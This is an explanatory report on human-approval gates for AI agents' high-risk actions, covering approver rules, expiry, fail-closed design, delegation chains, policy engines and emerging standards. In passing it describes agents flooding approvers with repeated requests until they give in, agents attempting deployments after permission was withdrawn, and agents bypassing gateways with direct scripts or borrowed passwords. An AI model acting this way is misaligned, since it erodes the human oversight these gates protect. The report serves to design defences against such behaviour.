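It is better to keep separate lists of who may approve an action and who may carry it out. Holloran argues that approvers must be allowed to do the action themselves, because otherwise a support worker who can't issue a $5,000 refund could get one issued by approving an agent's request. That rule works for refunds, but it could stop a head of customer data who owns a table but has no database login from approving changes to it. The gate should also check the list of approvers again just before the action runs, because people change jobs while requests wait.

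The most serious actions need two approvers. Schrock's draft allows a policy to require several, and Microsoft lists approval workflows that require a minimum number of approvers (a quorum) in its toolkit for governing agents. Both approvals must belong to the same attempt. If the head of customer data approved Monday's request and a security officer approved Tuesday's, a poorly designed system could wrongly count these as two approvals of the same request. Schrock's draft prevents this by including the same random identifier in everything the approvers of one attempt sign.

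A second approver helps more when the two people judge independently. With the best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people refused 75.8% of bad requests. Two such people would stop 94% if they missed requests independently, since 0.242 × 0.242 is about 0.06. The real figure is probably lower, because a request that deceives one careful person may well deceive another. Their judgments are likely to be more independent if they know different things, as the table's owner and a security officer would, and if the second person decides before seeing the first answer.

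Before an approver goes on holiday, the company should name a deputy for fixed dates, someone who knows the table and didn't start the agent. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) calls the authority a person holds at a particular time "standing", and proposes that the record show what standing the approver had when deciding. This matters for deputies because one who has authority on 1 December may no longer have it on the 8th. The absent owner shouldn't share a password with the deputy, because the log would then show the wrong person.

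### When nobody answers

The sample request has two deadlines. The head of customer data has four hours to answer, and an approval expires 15 minutes after it is given. They are separate because an approval that lasted four hours would leave a long time for the table to change, and 15 minutes is too short for someone in a meeting to answer.

If 5.40 p.m. passes without an answer, the gate can send the request to the deputy, hold it until morning or refuse it, but it must never treat silence as consent. Escalation suits urgent work, as long as each new recipient is entitled to approve. If the chain ends with whoever is on the IT help desk, the person answering has no reason to know about telephone orders. A customer cleanup can wait overnight, but the gate should then recount the rows and show the new figure.

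The gate must also fail closed, so that no large deletions run while the approval service is down. The delay can do harm, for instance when a security agent needs to lock an account that a thief is using. For such cases, a company can approve a narrow, reversible response in advance, so that the agent never has to choose between waiting and bypassing the gate.

The agent can do other work while it waits, but AWS warns that its service for running agents ends the session after 15 minutes if waiting for a person blocks the agent's regular health signal.

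The other work must not depend on the answer. For example, the agent shouldn't email the sales team a new customer total that assumes the deletion has happened. The harness can enforce this by holding any step that uses the pending action's result.

A waiting agent may also ask repeatedly. In five runtimes, Kodathala and colleagues got a model to raise 20 approval requests in one turn, and none of the seven cases they could measure had any limit. Their own design merges duplicates, allows one open request per session and three per approver, and locks out an agent after three refusals. Even so, repeated requests wore down their simulated approver in 45% to 60% of attempts. The fatigue model is invented, so the exact figure means little, but limits on requests clearly don't make up for an exhausted approver.

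A refusal doesn't have to end the task if the agent has an approved alternative. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, three of the models tried to publish code to a live system after the owner secretly withdrew permission. The gate refused, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to a test system instead, as its instructions allowed. For the customer table, the alternative could be to mark the 40,000 rows as inactive.

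### Requests from sub-agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents. In the sample request, the analyst started a cleanup agent, which passed the database work to a sub-agent. If the record named only the sub-agent, the gate might treat the analyst as an independent reviewer and send them the request for approval. The analyst could then approve a request that came from their own agent, even if nobody tried to get around the ban on self-approval.

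The gate therefore needs the harness or the company's sign-in service to supply the whole chain back to the person who began it. An agent's own statement about who sent it isn't enough, and Kodathala and colleagues give it no weight as a safeguard. For a scheduled job, the chain should end with the person responsible for the schedule.

A sub-agent should also inherit only the authority it needs for its task. If the analyst may read the customer table and change the product table, a sub-agent that only counts customers needs just the right to read the customer table. An approval that the cleanup agent received for one deletion shouldn't let its sub-agents delete anything else.

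Two proposals to the IETF, the body that develops technical standards for the internet, address parts of this. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a verifiable record of what a person delegated to an agent, including the original intent. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) uses an existing mechanism, Token Exchange, to swap an agent's credential for a weaker one before passing it on. Neither would show whether the analyst's vague "tidy the database" was meant to include deleting customers, so the request still has to go to a person.

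### How the 2026 designs compare

| Design | What it specifies | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Kodathala and colleagues | A separate gateway displays the real call, the approver's phone signs it, and the gateway runs only the saved call | Formal proofs and 27,108 scripted trials, with simulated people and language models as approvers |
| Santos-Grueiro | One complete, current approval at the moment the change takes effect | Formal proofs, and tests with five models and several real systems |
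| *ZeroGate* | A short-lived, single-use pass for one exact action | A prototype, with controlled tests of reuse, simultaneous requests and crashes |
| Pan and Hou | A saved call, named approvers, and an agent that keeps working | Use in one production system, where 20 of 85 tools require approval |
| Sohail and Haider | Permission checked again before execution, and confirmation within one conversation | 25 trials in a working business application |
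| Stevens | One hash for employee, task, ticket and message, with a recent sign-in | A working build, tried on support tickets |
| *OpenPort Protocol* | Separate credentials for agents and approvers | A specification |
| Schrock | A signed record that outsiders can check, with no self-approval | A draft, with machine-checked models of the protocol |
| Sure | A record of who had authority, what the gate decided and why | A proposed framework |

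The designs agree on the main points more than their different terms suggest. The first three all require the executed action to match the approved one, and their evidence for this requirement is strong because software can test it thousands of times. A company has little reason to build a gate without this requirement.

There is much less evidence on whether these gates lead to better decisions. Pan and Hou compared 50 tasks with and without their tool design, but they tested the design as a whole, not the approval step alone. Kodathala and colleagues found that 15 language models acting as approvers caught 98% of attacks when they saw the real call, compared with 30% when they saw the agent's description. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that looked similar to attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. These results are not direct evidence of how well people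 would do as approvers.

As Kodathala and colleagues read them, none of the ten runtimes produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. The runtimes save approvals as plain yes-or-no values, which anyone with access to the saved state could edit. A signed record fixes this, but Schrock cautions that it shows only that a key registered to the head of customer data signed this exact request. Whether the right person held the key depends on the company's directory, and no signature can show that the person understood what they were signing.

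Sure suggests a test that any company could run on its own records. The company changes one fact about an old request, such as removing the approver's authority, then replays the request without letting it take effect. If the gate still lets the request through, it wasn't checking that fact.

### What existing protocols provide

European payment rules from 2018 already solve part of this problem. When someone approves a remote payment, they must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code is valid only for that amount and that payee. Kodathala and colleagues take their second condition from this rule. For the customer table, the number of rows corresponds to the amount and the table to the payee, but approving a deletion also requires the list of rows and the state of the table, which have no equivalent in a payment.

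OAuth 2.0, the access standard mentioned earlier, traditionally describes permissions in broad terms such as "may delete customers". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023, lets a request include structured details such as "delete from the customer table, at most 40,000 rows". Each service must define what its details mean and enforce them. The extension doesn't by itself limit a permission to one use, and Schrock notes that it doesn't give auditors a named person's signature on the exact action to check later.

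Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a person approve a request on a separate device. An application asks the company's sign-in service to contact a particular person. If that person approves on their phone, the application receives a credential. The approver doesn't have to be using the application, so the request can reach the head of customer data while the analyst's agent runs elsewhere. On its own, CIBA carries only a short message for the approver, but an application can combine it with Rich Authorization Requests to describe the exact action.

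The credential that comes back normally lets the application act on the approver's behalf, so it should go to the gate, not the agent, and permit only the one deletion. The separate phone may matter less than it seems, since in Kodathala and colleagues' experiments it added no measurable protection over a trustworthy confirmation screen on the agent's own computer. By their analysis, though, that screen is no longer independent if an attacker controls the computer, so a phone is still the safer choice for the most serious actions.

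A company could build most of the gate from these parts today. The company itself would have to add the recount at execution, the second approver, the deputy and the lasting record.

An IETF working group adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which has a section on keeping a human in the loop. The group has since replaced it with its own draft. *Authorization use cases* (2026), another draft submitted to the IETF, lists "approval of final action parameters at execution time" among the requirements for agents. *AI Agent Authorization* (2026) would use Rich Authorization Requests to carry detailed policies instead of broad permissions. Drafts like these can change or lapse, and Schrock's expires on 10 February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

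## How could one approval rule reach every agent a company runs?

A company can bring nearly all its agents under one rule if it writes the rule once, keeps it in a central policy engine and enforces it in several places. The system the agents are trying to change should enforce the most important rules. For the customer deletion, the database would block the deletion of more than 1,000 rows without proof that the table's owner had approved. Products from different vendors have no settled way to exchange that proof, although drafts published in 2026 cover parts of the problem.

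### Where to enforce the rule

| Place | Agents it covers | Information available there | How an agent can get past it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vendor's managed settings | That vendor's agents, in sessions that read the settings | The tool or command, including work on local files | The employee uses another product | A separate policy for each product, which someone must recheck after every update |
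| A gateway | Any agent whose tool calls pass through it | The tool, its parameters, the user and the agent | A script connects to the database directly | A service that must never go down, and a description of every tool |
| The identity system | Any agent that signs in as itself | Who wants access, and to what | The agent uses a person's password or an old key | An identity for every agent, and frequent new credentials |
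| The target system | Everything that reaches it, including scripts and people | The exact change and the current data | An administrator switches the check off, or the agent finds a copy of the data elsewhere | Separate work on every system |

Managed settings cover the fewest agents, but they are the only option here that covers actions on an employee's laptop, such as deleting a local folder.

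A gateway is a server that receives tool calls from many agents and passes on those the rules permit. It works the same way whoever built the agent. Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) note in *Getting Cozy with COAZ* that a central IT team can run the gateway while other developers build the tools behind it. The two chair AuthZEN, the OpenID Foundation's working group on authorisation.

A gateway also receives the details of each call. *MCP authorization standards*, by Cerbos, which sells policy engines, argues that nobody can decide in advance whether a given agent, acting for a given user, may call a given tool with given arguments. But an agent that writes its own script can bypass the gateway. A company running agents can prevent this by having its database accept connections only from the gateway.

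The identity system can refuse credentials to an unregistered agent. This works less well when employees share their own passwords with agents, because the system then can't distinguish the agent from the employee. NIST calls this a common pattern in its August post and adds that anyone who obtains a long-lived key can use it. Issuing fresh credentials more often would help, but SpruceID (2026), an identity company, told NIST that MCP's current reliance on OAuth sign-ins already causes significant friction.

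A company can cover the most agents by enforcing the approval rule at the target system, where the agent is trying to act. *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. When an agent attempts a sensitive operation, the target system refuses and returns a signed description of what needs approval. The agent passes this description unaltered to an application, which sends it to the company's authorisation service. That service finds the right approver and, if the approver agrees, issues a credential for this one operation. The agent then tries again with the credential.

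The approver bases the decision on the target's signed description and treats anything the agent adds as advisory. For the customer table, a small service in front of the database could count the matching rows and sign a description that includes that count, 40,000.

This would stop even the script on a forgotten server, which doesn't read managed settings or use the gateway. The script may still have a valid database key, but it can't supply proof of approval, so it couldn't delete the rows.

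An approval rule can reach every agent only if it also applies to people, because a rule for agents alone would miss any agent that uses a person's login. Employees who delete more than 1,000 customer records by hand would then need approval too, which seems reasonable for such a rare action.

The target system can't always enforce the rule, because the company may not control that system. If the sales software keeps its own customer records on the vendor's servers, the retailer can't add a check there. The retailer can instead remove the built-in agent's right to merge records, or require the vendor to support approvals as a condition of the next contract.

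Few companies could rebuild every system they use, so it would make sense to start with the handful that hold shared records, send bulk messages, move money and deploy software. A gateway could then cover most other tools, and managed settings could cover work on laptops. All of these should query the same policy engine. Otherwise the company will have several copies of the 1,000-row limit, and someone will eventually change one without updating the others.

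### How a central policy engine decides

In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at SuperAgentX AI, a vendor, describe a policy engine for all of a company's agents. They also built a prototype.

Their engine first reduces every request to a standard form: who is asking, what action they want, what it would affect, and the context. It then compares the request with written statements. One of their examples, "ProductionDelete", requires an administrator's approval for any deletion from the production database. That is too blunt for the retailer, because it treats one row like 40,000 and lets any administrator approve. In plain pseudocode, the retailer's rule would be:

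```
RULE customer-deletions
WHEN an action deletes rows from the production customer table:
    IF the number of rows is unknown   -> DENY
    IF it is 1,000 or fewer            -> ALLOW and log
    IF it is more than 1,000           -> APPROVE
         by:         the table's owner, or a named deputy
         never by:   the person who started the agent
         no answer:  DENY
```

The line about an unknown number is easy to forget. In Raghav and colleagues' language, a statement with a condition applies only when the condition is true. Without that line, if the service that counts rows fails, "more than 1,000" may not evaluate to true, so the statement that requires approval wouldn't apply. A broader statement that lets analysts change the customer table could then allow the deletion.

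The engine's three decisions, Allow, Deny and Approve, correspond to the allow, deny and ask answers described earlier. An Allow takes effect only if the engine can also meet its other mandatory requirements, such as writing a log entry. An Approve grants no permission by itself; it suspends the action until a person in the named role decides.

When several statements match one request, Raghav and colleagues' engine evaluates all of them and applies the strictest decision. Suppose the retailer has three statements: analysts' agents may change the customer table, deletions of more than 1,000 rows need the owner's approval, and nobody may delete customers during the annual audit.

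| Request | Matching statements | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst's agent deletes 12 rows in June | Allow | Allow |
| The same agent deletes 40,000 rows in June | Allow, Approve | Approve |
| The same agent deletes 40,000 rows during the audit | Allow, Approve, Deny | Deny |
| A marketing agent deletes 12 rows in June | None | Deny |

The last row follows from the engine's default, which is to deny any request that matches no statement. IMDA recommends the same for new kinds of action. The company therefore has to write an Allow statement for every kind of ordinary work, which takes a lot of effort at first.

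The paper is inconsistent about whether a Deny always overrides an Allow. It does in the paper's description of the language, but the formal model compares the statements' priorities first, so a high-priority Allow could override a low-priority Deny. Two teams could build engines from the same paper and get opposite results. The prototype gave the expected answer in all nine tests of its decisions, but none involved priorities.

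Letting the strictest decision win is better for a company, because users can then add restrictions but can't remove the company's. Claude Code's deny, ask and allow rules already work this way. But nobody can grant an urgent exception just by adding an Allow. An administrator who must delete customers during the audit has to change the Deny statement, which at least leaves a clear record.

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. With 1,000 statements, the prototype typically decided in about 3 milliseconds and handled up to 238 requests a second. The fleet of 500 agents in the earlier example takes 100,000 actions a day, or just over one a second. The prototype was slower with 5,000 statements because the engine reads through the whole list, and one request in 20 took more than a tenth of a second.

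Extra checks can take much longer. Scanning a request for personal data added an average of 2.4 seconds in the prototype. An agent that takes 200 actions a day would spend eight minutes a day waiting for scans, so a company should scan only requests that might send personal data outside the company.

The design is weakest at the step before the rules, where a language model in the prototype translates a plain-language request into a standard action and target. The software adds the user's identity separately so that text planted by an attacker can't fake it. Raghav and colleagues report one test of the translation, a request to read customer data, which the model handled correctly. If the model described a deletion as an update, even an engine that worked correctly would apply the wrong rule.

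It is safer to work from the tool call, because the call is what will actually run.

### Translating one rule for many products

Even with a single engine, somebody must connect the rule to each product.

| Where the rule applies | What it becomes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A hook that reads each database command and consults the engine | A row count, and a way to reach the table's owner |
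| CoCo | The product's own prompt for the statement | The 1,000-row limit, and the owner's approval |
| A home-built agent | A call to the engine in the developer's approval function | Any guarantee that the developer wrote it |
| A gateway | A description that turns each database tool's calls into the engine's terms | A row count |
| The database | A row limit, with a check for proof of approval | The identity of whoever started the agent, unless the proof includes it |
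| The sales software | Whatever setting the vendor offers for merging records | A decision on whether merging counts as deleting |

COAZ, the framework from Tulshibagwale and Olivier's working group, would make the gateway's translation more uniform by defining a common way to convert a tool call into a request that a policy engine can process. In their example, an agent calls a tool named "get_customer". The gateway takes the user's identity from the sign-in credential, the action from the tool's name and the customer's number from the call. It then adds the agent's identity and a case number as context.

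That works well for a tool with one narrow job. A general database tool is harder, because its only parameter may be the text of a command. The gateway can pass that text to the engine, but something still has to work out that the command would delete 40,000 customer records.

The retailer could avoid much of this work by replacing the general tool with narrower ones. A tool called "delete inactive customers" could require a cutoff date and a maximum number of rows. The engine could then compare the maximum with the 1,000-row limit without interpreting any code, and the tool would enforce the maximum when it ran.

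### Why a tool's own label is not enough

MCP's "read-only" and "destructive" labels are only claims by a tool's maker, and the protocol can't verify them. A company that skipped the translation and wrote one short rule, "ask before using any destructive tool", would be relying on those claims.

A malicious maker could label a file-deleting tool as read-only. An honest maker could forget that a "read" operation also marks messages as seen, or could add a delete function in an update and leave the old label. Even an accurate label is as coarse as a tool's name, because both describe the whole tool rather than a particular call.

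COAZ has a similar weakness. Tools can replace its default translation with their own, so a careless or dishonest toolmaker could describe a deletion as something milder. A company should review these descriptions before its gateway relies on them.

Three checks make labels more useful:

1. The company keeps its own list of tools and labels, and reviews a tool again whenever its definition changes.
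2. A label can make the rules for a tool stricter but can never relax them.
3. A tool labelled read-only gets a database login that can only read. If the label is wrong, the deletion fails.

The third check is the strongest because it doesn't depend on anyone spotting the mistake.

### What a shared standard would have to contain

With a shared standard, a company would write far fewer of these translations. Most of the relevant work is at the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that develops sign-in and authorisation standards. Its AuthZEN interface for querying policy engines became final in January 2026, according to Cerbos. In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that the AuthZEN working group had adopted two more drafts, an early version of COAZ and the *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026). The second draft covers what happens when an action needs approval.

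| Part of the standard | What the customer rule needs | Closest work | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | One meaning for "delete", the number of records, and whether anyone can restore them | COAZ and MCP's tool labels | COAZ is in draft, and the labels are only hints |
| Requests and decisions | The exact action, the approver and a deadline | AuthZEN, McGuinness, and Rosomakho and colleagues | AuthZEN's basic interface is final, McGuinness's profile is a working group draft, and Rosomakho and colleagues' individual draft expires on 27 December unless renewed |
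| Precedence | Company limits that users can tighten but not loosen | Raghav and colleagues | A vendor's proposal |
| Minimum record | Who approved what, when and under which rule | McGuinness, Sure, and NIST's identity project | A draft, a proposed framework, and a project still deciding its scope |
| Conformance test | The same requests and correct answers for every product | An OpenID Foundation interoperability event | A call for participants |

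**Vocabulary** has progressed the least. COAZ gives every request the same structure, but in Tulshibagwale and Olivier's example the action is the name of the tool. One vendor's "delete_rows" and another's "purge_records" would still be different actions, and the retailer would have to list both. A common vocabulary would need names for a few dozen frequent actions and a standard way to state their effects.

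**Requests and decisions** have advanced furthest. McGuinness's profile keeps AuthZEN's yes-or-no answer. When an action needs approval, the engine returns no, with a note that someone can request approval until a stated time. After the approval, the gateway queries the engine again, and the action runs only if the answer is now yes.

The profile therefore includes the second check that a sound gate needs, while the sequence in Raghav and colleagues' paper goes straight from approval to execution. A product that doesn't support the extension will treat the first answer as a no, so the action won't run by accident.

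The profile also gives each request an identifier that survives a restart, so an agent can stop on Friday and another process can continue on Monday. It deliberately does not specify how approvers find and answer requests. The head of customer data could therefore have a separate inbox for each vendor's approval service, even if all the vendors follow the draft.

These drafts don't specify which approval rule takes precedence when rules conflict. McGuinness's profile doesn't define a language for approval rules, which gives companies freedom but leaves precedence unsettled. A standard could require that the strictest applicable rule prevail and that only a rule's owner may relax it.

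**The minimum record** must include more than the approver's name. McGuinness recommends keeping the identifier of the original refusal so an auditor can trace the refusal, the request, the approval and the second check. Sure's proposed record would also include the policy and its version, the evidence behind the decision, and a code for replaying it.

A standard should also require the record to show whether a person or software approved the request. McGuinness's profile accepts either, so a record marked "approved" doesn't by itself prove that anyone read the request.

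NIST's identity project could eventually show companies how to combine these parts, but the NCCoE is still asking whether a demonstration would be the best way to help and has not yet published a draft project description.

**A conformance test** would check that two products reach the same decision. According to a notice published alongside the OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to EMVCo Agentic Payments framework draft*, the foundation is recruiting vendors for an event to show that MCP clients, gateways and servers from different companies can work together securely. That will be useful, but a test of approvals would also need cases such as these:

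- The agent deletes 1,000 rows, then 1,001.
- The row count is missing.
- One rule allows the deletion, another requires approval and a third denies it.
- The person who started the agent tries to approve.
- The rule changes after the approval but before the deletion.
- The policy engine is unreachable.

Once a company has stated its rule, each case has a right answer, so software could run the whole test in minutes. If the testers gave the Allow rule the highest priority, the third case would also show the disagreement over priorities in Raghav and colleagues' design.

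### What could stop vendors and companies from adopting it

Agent vendors have mixed incentives. They already have a reason to make agents stop less often, and a common format would make it easier for customers to switch vendors. All five people whom the OpenID Foundation quotes in support of its June drafts work for companies that sell identity or access-control software, which benefit when authorisation moves out of the agent and into products like theirs. None of the five works for a company that makes a leading agent.

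But agent vendors also have something to gain. Nick Davis of Okta says in the announcement that agents reaching a policy boundary today work around it in increasingly complex ways. An agent that can request approval and resume later would finish more tasks, and large customers would be more willing to give it access. A gateway or database can also enforce a rule without much help from the agent's maker, since the agent only needs to pass on a request and try again.

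Customers are interested too. Olivier reports that delegation and human approval drew the most discussion at an AuthZEN session at Identiverse 2026, an identity conference, though identity specialists are not typical customers.

Competing proposals are another problem. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), a draft due to expire in August, proposes a different way to attach human-oversight requirements to an agent's credentials. Kumar has another profile for delegated agents. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so the number of drafts is weak evidence of support, but a vendor may reasonably wait to see which one others adopt.

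A harder obstacle is that products can use the same word for different actions. "Delete" removes a record permanently in one product but moves it to a recycle bin for 30 days in another. Merging two duplicate customer records also removes one of them, although the product may never call it a deletion. If a standard covers only action names, a vendor could comply while its "merge" button removes thousands of customer records without approval. The standard also has to describe effects, and somebody has to test that the descriptions are true.

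Agents the company doesn't know about remain a problem under any standard. An employee's personal agent, for example, won't follow a format that nobody configured it to use. The standard can still help indirectly by making it easier for databases and other target systems to require proof of approval from everything that connects to them.

### Should every company gate the same actions?

There are good reasons not to have a universal list of actions that need approval. Deleting 1,000 customer records may be a disaster for a small clinic but routine for an advertising company. A list would also go out of date as new tools appeared, and companies might treat it as complete and ignore dangerous actions that weren't on it. A list long enough to avoid that would give approvers too many requests to read properly.

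A mandatory gate can cause harm. Raghav and colleagues give the example of an agent at a liquefied natural gas terminal. The agent is allowed to stop the transfer immediately when sensors confirm a leak, but it needs a supervisor's approval to restart. A universal rule that agents must ask before halting industrial equipment would delay the shutdown that makes the terminal safe.

Their banking example requires approval at a different point. An agent that detects likely fraud may temporarily hold a transaction, but it needs a fraud officer's approval to reject the transaction or block the account. Both examples use the same rule language. Raghav and colleagues call these rule sets "policy packs" and expect each industry to have its own.

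Companies can write approval rules in the same format but set different thresholds. A bank could require approval for payments above $1 million and a shop for payments above $500, and both rules would have the same fields for the action, limit and approver. One gateway product could then serve both companies, and an auditor could read either rule without learning a new system.

A common format can't make a company choose a sensible limit. The retailer could set its threshold at a billion rows and still comply. But it would have to write that number down, and a customer, insurer or auditor could ask why it was so high.

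### One standard that spread and one that struggled

Payment-card security rules show how a standard can spread without a law requiring it. In 2004 the major card networks combined their separate rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It sets specific requirements, such as a ban on shops storing a card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment.

The card networks enforce the standard through contracts. Banks that process card payments must make their merchants comply, and a merchant that refuses may face extra charges or lose the ability to take cards. Large merchants need a formal assessment each year, while many small ones complete a questionnaire. Recent versions let companies decide how often to perform certain checks if they document the risk analysis behind the choice. An approval standard could let companies set their approval thresholds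 on the same condition.

PCI DSS also shows the limits of certification. The retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013, a few months before it disclosed that thieves had taken about 40 million customers' card details.

The Extensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) fared much worse. The standards body OASIS published it in 2003 as a common language for access rules, with a policy engine that applications could query. It was technically capable: it could attach duties to a decision, such as writing a log entry, and offered several methods for settling conflicts between rules.

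That flexibility made XACML difficult to use. Its policies were long and hard to read, and two companies could combine the same rules by different methods and get different answers. Developers had to change each application to query the engine, and each company had to agree on its own names for roles, actions and data. Some large organisations used XACML, but it never became the normal way for business software to control access.

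McGuinness's profile still uses XACML's division between the component that makes a decision and the one that enforces it. AuthZEN is less ambitious than XACML, since it standardises the request for a decision and the response but lets each company choose its own policy language. This should make it easier to adopt, though vendors still have to build support into every product, as they had to with XACML.

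The biggest difference between the precedents is that card networks could make compliance a condition of taking payments, while no comparable group could require XACML. Agents that spend money may be the first to face similar pressure, because EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, has drafted a framework for agent payments, and the OpenID Foundation has responded to it. Nobody has equivalent power over an agent that deletes a retailer's customer records, but large companies could demand approval support in their contracts with vendors.
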